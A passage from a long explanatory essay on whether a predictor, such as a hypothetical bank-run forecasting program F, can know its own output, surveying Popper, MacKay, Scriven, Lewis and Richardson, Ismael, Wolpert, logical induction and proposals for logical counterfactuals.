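Following the rule would take a forecaster a lot of computation. The agent in Slepnev's model checks whether a proof exists by using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A real F could only check proofs up to some length. Since a proof of RUN and a proof of QUIET together make a proof that F prints something, the check has to cover proofs as long as the two combined. If the genuine proof of QUIET runs to billions of lines, the check has to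 cover proofs at least that long, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

The rule also protects only a program that reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses "Low", which yields 1, although "Med" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. A proof searcher looking for this program's best option can prove that it never chooses Med, and therefore that choosing Med would yield 3, so it may recommend Med. The engineer's separate program has the same problem if it searches for proofs about an F that doesn't have the rule. Adding the rule to the engineer's program wouldn't help, because the proofs are about F's output.

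F might also trigger the rule by relying on a false axiom, since it needs axioms about the bank as well as about numbers. If F then proved that it would print something, it would leave the screen blank for a reason that had nothing to do with the bank. LawZero's hypothetical questions cover many possible forecasts, so F would need the rule for each. If a false axiom let F prove that it wouldn't print 1, it would print 1, and with the original reaction function the risk of a run would rise to 0.85.

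Even with true axioms, the rule prevents the engineers from proving some useful guarantees using only F's own axioms. For example, they might want to prove that F never prints 1 when the bank is sound. If they could prove this from F's axioms alone, F could find the same proof and print 1. So no such proof exists unless the axioms are faulty, and the engineers would need stronger axioms than F's.

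The rule doesn't remove the backward reasoning in Eisenstat's example either. F's axioms show that QUIET is provable, so F could leave the screen blank only if it had first proved that it would print something. So when F supposes that the screen is blank, it can infer that its axioms have led it to a false conclusion. This doesn't matter to the depositors in W, but it could in a town where the bank's payment software relied on proofs from the same axioms.

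Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He isn't sure that an agent that could edit its code would keep it. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version, in which an agent immediately takes any action it assigns probability 0, may only raise that probability to something infinitely small.

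The rule enforces only limited ignorance. If F checks proofs only up to a fixed length, anyone with enough time can prove that F prints "no run" by running it. That proof is too long for F to have found before it answered.

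## Whether a predictor can know its own output before giving it

The chicken rule, which F's programmers added, is the only thing that stops F from proving in advance what it will print. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers asked whether a predictor must be ignorant of its own output even without such a rule. They were interested in free will, so they wrote mostly about people, but many of their arguments apply to any deterministic machine. For a program, "knowing" its output can mean that it has correctly derived the output from its code and data and stored the result before the answer reaches the screen.

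In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) sorts the main arguments by the kind of limit they describe. Karl Popper's argument is about what computers can do, Donald MacKay's is about what people can believe, and Scriven's own is about what a predictor can infer.

### Out-of-date information

Popper's paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), grew out of a talk he gave in November 1948, according to the Online Archive of California. It considers a calculating machine in a world of classical physics, where the laws and the present state of things fix everything that happens later. Popper holds that even there the machine can't fully predict its own future. In outline, the argument is:

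1. The machine is part of the world it predicts.
2. To calculate its own future state in full, it needs a complete description of its present state.
3. Storing that description takes time and changes the machine's memory, which is part of its state.
4. So by the time the description is complete, it describes an earlier state.

If each simulated step takes the machine at least one real step, it can never bring the old description up to date by calculating forward from it, because it keeps running while it calculates. The hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same problem with his autobiography. After a year of writing, he has covered only the first day of his life.

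This reply also requires that the machine have no quicker way to find out its later states than going through them. Some machines do have a quicker way. For example, a digital clock could calculate in a moment what it will display at noon a year from now.

The argument is also about the machine's complete state, but F's forecast is a single number, which F may be able to derive without describing every cell of its memory. F's code and Monday's data also don't go out of date while F runs, as long as nothing overwrites them.

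### Porridge or prunes

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay, a physicist who went on to study the brain, imagines a man choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Suppose the man's brain is a deterministic mechanism, and an observer knows its state and everything that could affect it. MacKay accepts that the observer could predict the choice if he kept the prediction to himself. But if the man reads the prediction, his brain changes, and the prediction no longer rests on an accurate description of it. The observer could try to allow for this change, but he would then have to allow for the effects of that adjustment, and so on without end. MacKay credits Popper with the basic point.

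A correct forecast can exist even when the series of corrections is endless. F's corrections for the bank also never end, but they converge to 0.25. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that forecasters can sometimes allow for the effects of their own public forecasts in this way.

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), MacKay considers a scientist who describes how fast a man is breathing and then shows him the description. Reading it may excite the man and change his breathing, but the scientist can calculate this effect in advance and write a description that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay thinks this is impossible for the part of the brain that will store the description. For the description to be accurate beforehand, that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description will produce.

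That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could give the man a complete description of his own brain. But "You will have porridge" says very little about his brain, and whether it comes true depends on how he reacts. Here are three invented eaters:

| Eater | If told "porridge" | If told "prunes" | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature of habit | eats porridge | eats porridge | "porridge" |
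| Suggestible | eats porridge | eats prunes | both |
| Contrary | eats prunes | eats porridge | neither |

MacKay's argument leaves open the possibility that the first two eaters could hear a true forecast. His more defensible claim is that they have no obligation to believe it. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) defines "unconditional assent" as the assent people owe to a claim, whether they like it or not, once they accept the theory and data behind it. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data, for example, has to accept their date for the next eclipse. But if the suggestible eater were told "porridge", he would be right to believe it, and he would have been just as right to believe "prunes", so the facts about him don't commit him to either.

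The man who eats porridge out of habit is a harder case for MacKay, who would probably say that the man could still defy the forecast. But if the man's brain is deterministic and leads him to eat porridge whatever forecast he reads, it is unclear in what sense he could defy it.

MacKay goes further and says that a forecast the man would be wrong to believe isn't "the truth", even while the observer keeps it secret, because the truth is something anyone would be right to believe. This seems too strong, since "Nobody has told Anna about her party" can be true even though telling Anna would make it false.

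### A chooser who works out the forecast

MacKay's observer can be right if he keeps quiet. Scriven describes a chooser who defeats even a secret forecast by working it out for himself. His argument has three conditions:

1. The chooser is rational, and has at least two alternatives that he could carry out if he decided to.
2. He wants to prove the predictor wrong, and doing so is worth more to him than the difference between his best and worst alternatives.
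3. He knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that he will turn left. By the third condition he can work this out, and by the second he will then turn right. The information therefore implied something false, so some of it was false. If all of the information is true, it can't imply which way he will turn.

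Scriven calls such a chooser "contrapredictive". A chooser who works out the forecast and then does something else leaves the predictor no chance of being right, whereas picking at random from ten alternatives would leave the predictor one chance in ten.

Reversing the prediction before giving it, which people often suggest first, doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work out the reversal too and act against the final prediction. Predicting only how often he will do something doesn't help much either. Scriven says that if the predictor expects him to turn left 30 percent of the time, he can turn left 70 percent of the time. Reversing a forecast of 50 percent gives 50 percent again, but he could contradict that forecast by always turning left.

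Another objection is that if a predictor knew everything about the man, he would be unable to do anything other than what was predicted. Scriven replies with an experiment on himself. Somebody who knows little about him guesses which way he will turn his head and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand, so Scriven has almost certainly defied the psychologist's prediction at least once. But this assumes that the psychologist would have predicted something, and Scriven's own theorem implies that complete knowledge of him would yield no prediction. The experiment does establish that a person can respond to "left" by turning right and to "right" by turning left, which Scriven admits is a fairly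 trivial feat.

A computer can do this too. Scriven points out that it is easy to program one with contrary motivation and to give it the same information as the predictor. He concludes that physical determinism is either false or doesn't make every system predictable. He sees no threat to determinism itself, because someone could still explain the choice exactly afterward.

### Who finishes first

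In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out a hidden premise in this argument. They say the predictor's failure is interesting only if he does as well as anyone possibly could, so he needs perfect knowledge, perfect reliability and enough time to finish his calculation. The chooser, whom they call the avoider, needs all of these as well to find out which prediction he has to defy. Scriven explicitly gives them to the avoider but doesn't notice that the predictor needs them too.

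Both men can have the necessary knowledge and reliability, but they may not both have enough time, because how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that some pair of amounts of calculation is enough for both.

A simple case shows how the premise can fail. Suppose that the only way to predict the avoider is to follow his calculation to its end, and that the only way to duplicate the prediction is to follow the predictor's. If the avoider can do *a* steps and the predictor *p* steps, then

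- the predictor finishes only if *p* is at least *a* + 1;
- the avoider finishes only if *a* is at least *p* + 1.

No two numbers satisfy both conditions. If the avoider has 1,000 steps and the predictor 5,000, the predictor follows the avoider until he runs out of time, sees that he then turns left by default, and correctly predicts "left". If the avoider has 10,000 steps instead, the predictor runs out first and has to guess, and the avoider can work out the guess and do the opposite.

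Lewis and Richardson draw a graph whose axes show how much calculation the predictor and the avoider can each do. One region contains the points where the predictor finishes its calculation, and another those where the avoider does. Scriven's argument works only if the regions overlap. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think they overlap, and treat his conclusion as evidence that they don't. At any point in the overlap, a predictor with perfect knowledge would have finished a flawless calculation and still got the wrong answer.

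Lewis and Richardson think ordinary language hides the problem. "Both can in principle do enough calculation" could mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough time. They accept both claims. But the sentence could also mean that a single predictor and a single avoider could each have enough time against the other, which is the Compatibility Premise.

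Scriven might respond by giving the avoider unlimited time, so that he doesn't have to choose until he has either duplicated the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either the predictor or the avoider finished calculating, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, so the avoider would have to be able to calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

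### How a program can contain its own code

For programs, we can make Lewis and Richardson's distinction exact, but we need a program that can examine itself. It might seem that no program could contain its own complete text, because the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. Programmers avoid this by storing a template with a gap in it, and filling the gap with a quoted copy of the template. This program in the language Python prints exactly its own two lines:

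```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores the template in `t`. In the template, `%r` marks the gap, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign when Python fills the gap. The second line puts a quoted copy of `t` into the gap and prints the result. The quoted copy reproduces the first line, and the rest of the template reproduces the second.

A longer program can use the same trick if its template includes the extra lines. It can also store its text instead of printing it, then search it, measure it or reason about it. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) implies that some program can do with its own text anything that a program can do with a text. In practice, a program can often read its own file from disk, although that file may not be the version that is running.

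Now suppose that someone writes a forecasting program, P, which reads the text of any program and tries to say whether it will return "red" or "green". An opponent writes this:

```
D:  construct the text of D
    run P on that text and wait for its forecast
    if the forecast is "red", return "green"; otherwise return "red"
```

Suppose a program D runs the forecaster P on D's own text and returns the opposite of P's forecast. If P makes a forecast about D, the forecast is wrong. If P never makes one, D waits forever and returns nothing. A second forecaster can predict D correctly whenever D returns an answer, by running P on D's text and reversing the forecast. But a new version of D can be written that runs the second forecaster instead of P. Every forecaster therefore has a contrary program that it can't predict, although some other forecaster can predict that program if it returns an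 answer.

F can't compute its output in advance by running a copy of itself on the same data, either. The copy would start another copy, which would start another, and none of them would ever finish. If F did finish after T steps, its run would include all T steps of the copy and at least one more to read the result, so T would be at least T + 1, which is impossible.

### Handing the forecast over

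The race between predictor and avoider no longer matters if the predictor has to tell the avoider its forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if it is fed the prediction "green", and green if it is fed "red". It is deterministic and simple enough to build on a tabletop. Even a predictor with unlimited time can't give the box a correct prediction, because the box flashes only after receiving it.

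But in a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe long ago fix which light will flash. So it seems a machine that knew this state should be able to give the box a correct prediction. Ismael's answer has two parts.

One argument is that no machine inside the universe could know the complete state. Classical physics allows something unrecorded to interfere with the outcome, however many past events the machine has recorded. To be certain, the machine would also have to know that there is nothing beyond what it has recorded, and collecting more facts can't establish that. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so influences that could reach the box before it acts may come from too far away for the predictor to have detected them. In the talk abstract *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), Ismael goes further and says that no all-knowing predictor could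 exist in the world under any theory.

The prediction is also one of the causes of the event. Before the machine can work out which light will flash, it has to know what it will tell the box. Ismael calls this interference, and compares it to someone who writes a contrary program and then tries to guess its output, but has to type the guess into the program. The programmer is bound to fail despite knowing everything about the program.

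The first part applies to the computer that runs F. Only the second part applies to F's output, because that output is a logical fact and nothing from a distant star can change it.

A forecast can be true even if it influences what it predicts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968) considers a man who finds and reads a book, written before his birth, that records everything he will do. Goldman argues that the book could still be right, and the man's actions still voluntary, if its author allowed for how he would react to reading it. The creature of habit and the suggestible eater could both own such a book, but no book that the contrary eater consults before breakfast could be right about what he eats at breakfast. Determinism implies that the laws and the earlier circumstances, including the book he reads, fix what he eats, not that there is a book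 he could consult that would correctly predict it.

### Wolpert's theorems

The physicist David Wolpert proved limits of this kind in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) without assuming anything about speed, memory or determinism. He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device has two features in each history: a setup, which covers how someone has prepared it and what question they have asked, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". Each conclusion must occur in at least one history. The device can infer a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct conclusion in every history in which the device has that setup.

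No device can infer everything. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?" To be correct, it would have to conclude "yes" exactly when its conclusion was "no", which happens in no history. Ismael gives almost the same example.

Two devices can't always infer each other's conclusions if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose A must answer whether B's conclusion is "yes", and B must answer whether A's conclusion is "no". A is right only if their conclusions match, and B is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. This supports Lewis and Richardson's suspicion that a perfect predictor and a perfect avoider can't exist together, and the argument doesn't rely on counting steps of calculation.

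The theorems allow a lot of self-knowledge. A device always answers the question "Is your conclusion 'yes'?" correctly, because either conclusion is correct. Answering the impossible question, "Is your conclusion 'no'?", would take the same information. That question is impossible to answer correctly because the device must give its answer as the conclusion that the question is about. If the device had a separate log, it could record there that its conclusion would be "no", and then conclude "no". The theorem about a single device wouldn't prevent this.

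### A program that always prints 0.25

Izolda Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from this literature, that a physical agent's prediction of itself is "objectively impossible". A short program called K is a counterexample:

```
K:  construct the text of K
    check that only the last line writes to the screen, and that it writes 0.25
    if so, write "K will print 0.25" in the log
    print 0.25
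```

The log entry is true, K derived it from its own code, and K made it before printing anything. Popper's argument doesn't apply, because the text of K stays the same while K runs and K never needs a description of its working memory. Scriven's argument doesn't apply either, because nothing in K makes it do the opposite of what it forecasts. K is predicting its output even though its programmers chose the number, because it derives the output from its code, just as the trader does when she works out what F will print.

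K knows its whole output in advance because that output is trivial, but more useful programs can also know something about theirs. Suppose F runs a ten-hour simulation, then raises any result below 0.05 to 0.05 before printing it. In its first second, F could prove from its code that it won't print 0.01, but it wouldn't yet have determined whether it would print 0.25 or 0.30.

So there are at least three claims that people might have in mind when they call an output unpredictable. They might mean that the code and input don't fix it, that the system can't work it out in advance from inside, or that nobody can truthfully announce it to the system. These come apart:

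| System | Do the code and input fix the output? | Can the system work it out early? | Can someone truthfully announce it to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | yes | yes | yes |
| A program that adds up a million transactions | yes | only by doing the sum | yes |
| Ismael's box | yes | yes, once it has the forecast | no |
| A quantum random-number generator | no | no | only by luck |

The adding program ignores announcements, so anyone who has already done the sum can tell it the total. An observer who knows what forecast the box will receive can say which light will flash, as long as he doesn't feed that answer to the box.

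Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* asks a similar question about people, namely whether a free choice is indeterminate in fact, only as far as anyone can know, or in MacKay's logical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* also separates being determined from being predicted. It suggests that determinism alarms people because it means the distant past fixes what they do, whether or not anyone could foresee it.

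The chicken rule belongs with the contrary cases because it makes F act contrary to its own proofs. By Scriven's argument, the rule works because true axioms can't imply a forecast that F would find and then falsify. Adding such a rule to K would produce a different program, whose output could no longer be determined just by reading its last line.

### When the alternatives close

Suppose F starts work at 8:00. At 8:20 it finishes calculating and stores 0.25 in memory, and at 9:00 it displays the number. Given these data, a blank was never logically possible. But until 8:20, F hasn't derived anything that rules out a blank, unless it has found a shortcut. A blank is therefore still possible given what F has derived, and F can give it a probability above zero and condition on it. Some theories of logical counterfactuals start from this kind of uncertainty.

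If F keeps track of what it has derived, at twenty past eight it assigns probability 0 to a blank, although the depositors have seen nothing. K rules out every alternative to 0.25 as soon as it has read its own last line.

When the question about a blank becomes contradictory depends on who is reasoning. An engineer with a faster computer and the same data could know F's output at one minute past eight, and would then find the question contradictory while F could still evaluate it. The trader, working with a pencil, might not know the output until Thursday. Lewis and Richardson's point about time applies here. A program that compares its possible outputs before selecting one generally can't know the result before it finishes comparing them, but a larger program might.

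Ismael gives the example of asking a predictor what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so the facts don't constrain its reply, and it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. She suggests that people use the same freedom when they decide what to do. She thinks a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind, because someone who decides to go for a walk by concluding "I will decide to go for a walk" can't be wrong.

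This is ordinary freedom of choice in a person, but it can be a fault in a forecaster. Suppose the bank's depositors are as suggestible as the second eater, so that a run follows if F predicts one and doesn't if F predicts a quiet week. Either forecast would be accurate. F's evidence about the bank can't determine which one it gives, so something in its code must, and that might be a preference about the outcome.

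Having an alternative open also doesn't answer the manager's question. At ten past eight, F can estimate how likely a run is if it returns a blank, but like the auditor, it would find out only what a blank indicates. At half past eight, it can no longer make that estimate, although it can still estimate how likely a run is if the screen is empty.

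## Proposals for what a logical counterfactual is

Several researchers have tried to work out what it would mean for F itself to return a blank, and which conclusions should follow. The earlier examples suggest three tests for any such account:

- The explosion test: supposing that F returns a blank must not make every conclusion true. (Logicians say that a contradiction "explodes" because everything follows from it.)
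- The banknote test: an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note must conclude that the $10 note pays more, whichever one it is going to take.
- The copy test: the account must settle which other systems would behave differently if F did. When the rating agency has a copy of F, the risk of a run is 0.18 if only the bank's screen is blank and 0.10 if the copy returns a blank too.

The copy test also covers systems that aren't exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who takes the same action as an agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite action otherwise. The opponent's action depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance, and a good account should reflect both. It should also cover people who act on a rough model of the agent without having seen its code.

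### A market in unproved sentences

Soares and Fallenstein thought that a better understanding of logical uncertainty might help with these questions, but no satisfactory theory of it existed when they wrote. Garrabrant and colleagues later proposed one called logical induction, which works like a stock market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.30. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences while many simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares.

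A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit, which roughly means earning unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. ("Efficient" means that a computer can work out the trader's strategy in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical calculation.)

A trader can profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence and its negation cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1, because one of them must be true. To prevent this, the prices have to add up to about $1. Other traders look for other patterns, so if there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n. If a program returns only numbers in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this, often long before anyone could run the program to the end.

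Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, but it shows that a computer could in principle assign sensible probabilities to logical facts.

Suppose that, before anyone has worked out F's output, the sentence "F returns a blank on Monday's data" costs 5 cents in the market and "F returns a blank and there is a run" costs 2 cents. Given a blank, the probability of a run is then 2/5, or 0.40, and the probability of no run is about 0.60, so supposing a blank doesn't make every sentence true.

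This may change once somebody proves that F returns 0.25. Garrabrant and colleagues compare two answers to the question of what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. The theorem was proved the next year, so it now also follows logically that 1 = 2. The earlier answer seems more reasonable. An inductor has to allow that the theorem might be false until someone proves it, so its answers up to then are probably reasonable too. But Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this, because the price of a disproved sentence goes to 0 in the limit. Conditioning therefore passes the explosion test only while F's output is still in doubt.

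### Prices that depend on themselves

A logical inductor can be a deterministic program. Its future prices are then logical facts, and the market includes sentences about them. If each day has its own sentence of the form "today's price for a given claim is above 70 cents", the inductor learns to price these sentences close to $1 when they are true and close to $0 when they are false, except when the price in question is almost exactly 70 cents.

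It can also handle sentences about their own prices. For example, a sentence might be true if its price on a given day is below 80 cents, and false otherwise. Traders would buy shares if the price were clearly below 80 cents, because each share would be worth $1, and sell if it were clearly above, because the shares would be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents. It ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 percent.

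They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that "you will assign this claim a probability below 80 percent at 10 a.m. tomorrow". Growing confident that the claim is true makes it false, and growing confident that it is false makes it true, so the person's probability ends up hovering around 80 percent. Any forecaster who has to tell Ismael's box "red" or "green" will be wrong, but a forecaster's probability can settle on the boundary between the two answers.

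A stable price exists because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as the price changes. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, there might be no stable price. The algorithm searches for prices that still hold after the traders react to them, much as F searches for a forecast that is still correct after the depositors read it.

An inductor can even condition on its own future output. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if the inductor's price for it next month is below 50 cents. Given that the price will be exactly 50 cents, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability near 0, because the sentence would be false. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns about one half. Both answers are sensible, but they concern what one could infer from the price, not what would happen if the inductor's code produced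 a different price.

### The note that the agent never takes

An agent could use a logical inductor to make decisions by taking whichever note has the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking that note. Scott Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this method can fail the banknote test.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. Every day it bets that if the agent takes the $5 note, the note will pay $5, and that if the agent takes the $10 note, the note will pay less than $5. These bets are conditional, so the trader gets its stake back if the condition isn't met. The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The bet about the $5 note is then correct, and the bet about the $10 note is void. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

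This shows only that some logical inductors fail the test. A comment on the post points out that an inductor would choose correctly here if its prices were logically consistent and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. But the point of using an inductor is to handle decisions where the agent can't prove what each option would yield.

Garrabrant considers a repair called exploration. A pseudorandom routine selects a small fraction of days on which the agent takes a note regardless of its expected payoff. The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the $10 note, and eventually the agent takes the $10 nearly all the time. But an agent that makes many decisions could do great harm by deliberately taking a bad option on some of them.

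Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that exploring an action can differ from choosing it, especially in how predictable it is. In his example, the agent still does better by taking the $10, but it gets a much bigger reward if the inductor predicted that it would take the $5. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever note the agent explores. Judging by the days when the agent explores, the $10 is always better, so the agent settles on it and misses the bigger reward.

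Exploration would have the same limitation for F. Suppose F wrote a blank to the sealed file on a few Mondays that the fund's program, G, couldn't foresee. The fund would have acted on the number G expected, so in weeks like the one where F wrote 0.94, the risk after an exploratory blank would still be about 0.94. This matches the answer for a register intervention, whereas an algorithm intervention gave 0.11. But a copy of F that ran the same pseudorandom routine would go blank on the same Mondays, so exploration would change the copy's output but not G's prediction.

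Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that an agent has already worked out. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10, and it knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a much more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent gets a large reward if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0, but an agent that uses an inductor learns to take the $10 every time. When the bit is 0, the large reward isn't available, and when it is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who keep a secret by acting the same way whether or not they have one.

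Updateless decision theory solves such problems by choosing a policy from the beliefs the agent had before it learned the bit. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can return to those beliefs because it has a prior, but when Garrabrant wrote, nobody knew how to do the equivalent with an inductor. F's engineers would have a similar difficulty getting F to answer the manager at half past eight using its beliefs from ten past eight. F could store the old beliefs, but at that time it might not have worked out how depositors react to an empty screen either.

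### Training on suppositions

Conditioning gives a probability for a run by dividing by the probability of a blank. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes a scheme that avoids the division. (A Garrabrant inductor is another name for a logical inductor.) It works like this:

1. Before acting, the agent runs the market once for each action it could take, and gives the traders that action as an input.
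2. Each run produces its own set of prices, which serve as a prediction of the world in which the agent takes that action.
3. The agent takes the action whose predicted world is best.
4. The traders gain or lose money only on the predictions they made for the action that the agent actually took.

The scheme passes the explosion test because it gives the traders a possible output as an input instead of adding it to the axioms. F's engineers could still get a prediction for a blank after learning that F returns 0.25.

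But the agent can still take the wrong banknote. If the traders with the most money predict that taking the $5 note pays $5 and taking the $10 note pays nothing, the agent takes the $5. Those traders are right about the $5, and their prediction about the $10 is never tested because the agent doesn't take it. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and thinks it probably produces such spurious counterfactuals.

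The copy test has the same gap. On every past Monday, F and the agency's copy returned the same number. One trader might assume that the copy always matches F's supposed output, and another might work out what the copy really returns. Their predictions agree whenever the supposed output is the real one, and the market scores only those predictions. The training record therefore can't show whether the copy would go blank if F did.

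### Forgetting what F returns

The proposals so far involve reasoning about an output that the code rules out. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong instead suggests that, if the known facts leave only one possible output, we erase facts about the agent until several outputs are consistent with what remains. We can then compare these possibilities by ordinary reasoning, without contradiction.

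Leong's main example is the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. A man who sees $1,000,000 in box B can infer that he will take only B, so strictly speaking he has nothing to decide. Leong erases the man's decision, which also means erasing the fact that box B is full. Two consistent possibilities remain. In the better one, the man is someone who takes only B, finds it full and gets $1,000,000. In the other, he is someone who takes both boxes, finds B empty and gets $1,000.

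The method passes the banknote test easily. An agent that knows it always picks the best-paying option can only take the $10, so it has to forget that it always chooses this way. It then knows only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise, and a lower p clearly pays more. Leong points out that the agent doesn't need to explore. In his view, tricks such as the chicken rule let an agent act as if it had forgotten.

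It is difficult to choose what to erase. For example, the earlier version of F returns a blank only if withdrawals are high. In a week when they were normal, if an engineer forgets the week's transactions but remembers F's code, a blank becomes possible, but it implies that withdrawals were high and that a run is likely. If he forgets the code and remembers the transactions, a blank implies neither. Leong would presumably prefer forgetting the code, since he wants to forget facts about the agent that don't affect the outcome. But the engineer needs some causal model of the bank to know which facts those are, and Leong says he starts from one.

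The result of the copy test also depends on what the engineer remembers. Leong describes two people who must each choose A or B, and a predictor who knows that both will choose A. If one of them hears only that the other will choose A, he will treat the other's choice as fixed, but if he hears instead that the other will make the same choice as he does, he will treat it as depending on his own. Both statements are true of the same situation. In the bank's case, an engineer who forgets F's output but remembers that the agency's copy returned 0.25 will put the risk at 0.18, while one who remembers only that the copy always matches F will put it at 0.10.

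Leong concludes that whether two decisions are linked depends more on what one knows about the world than on the world itself. That may be right, but the manager still has to be told which facts to remember. Leong says his treatment is informal, and that someone still needs to find general techniques for erasing information and establish when they work.

He has also made the related point that an oracle's prediction has to be true only in the actual world. He applies it to a betting puzzle that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox in nine games out of ten. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before a woman places her bet, an oracle tells her whether she will win it. Whichever answer she hears, betting on the Red Sox looks better by 1. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses 0.70 per game on average,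 although always betting on the Yankees would gain her 0.70.

Leong thinks the bettor's mistake is to assume that "you will win" would still be true if she bet on the other team. The oracle can truthfully tell her that she will win if the Yankees are going to win and she would bet on them after hearing this. It doesn't follow that she would also have won by betting on the Red Sox.

Vladimir Nesov suggested, and Leong accepted, that the principle should instead require the prediction to be true in the world where the oracle delivers it, which may not be the actual world. Suppose the oracle charges a ruinous fee after every prediction. The woman would then do best to be someone who would falsify any prediction she heard, so that the oracle could never truthfully give her one. When she considers what she would do on hearing a prediction, she is considering a situation that never arises. Either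 version of the principle explains why the manager can't get an answer from F's published forecast. The forecast of 0.25 only has to be accurate when the screen shows 0.25, whatever the risk would be with an empty screen.

### No fact of the matter, or a different program

Jessica Taylor, another developer of logical induction, doubts that anyone will find a good account of logical counterfactuals. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she argues that reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. Her example is a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X although it felt free to take Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y on those observations, which is impossible.

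One of her alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what each action would imply. Afterward only one action is possible, and the question no longer arises. On this view, no fact answers the manager's question about F, although people who haven't finished the calculation can still reason about its unknown result.

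This view explains why the question seems to make sense at ten past eight but not at half past. But Taylor points out that it makes judging another agent's choice hard, since the two agents may know different things about what was possible. The view also does badly on the banknote test, because spurious proofs can mislead a robot that relies on logical "if … then" sentences. She thinks nonrealists would probably need something like the chicken rule.

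Taylor prefers her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. One program can't follow two policies (a policy is a rule that gives an action for every series of observations). So if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been something else, such as B, and it would have seen B when it looked. The robot's mistake was to imagine acting differently while still having read the same code.

In the bank example, this means that if the predictor had returned a blank on Monday's data, it would have been some program other than F. That supposition is consistent, so it passes the explosion test regardless of who makes it or when. Taylor also thinks it removes the spurious proofs. Such a proof relies on A returning X, but a robot that considers taking Y supposes that its code isn't A, so the proof doesn't apply.

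The drawback is that the past changes too. If the code had been B, the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Perhaps the bank ordered a more cautious program because it was short of cash, in which case a blank is bad news again.

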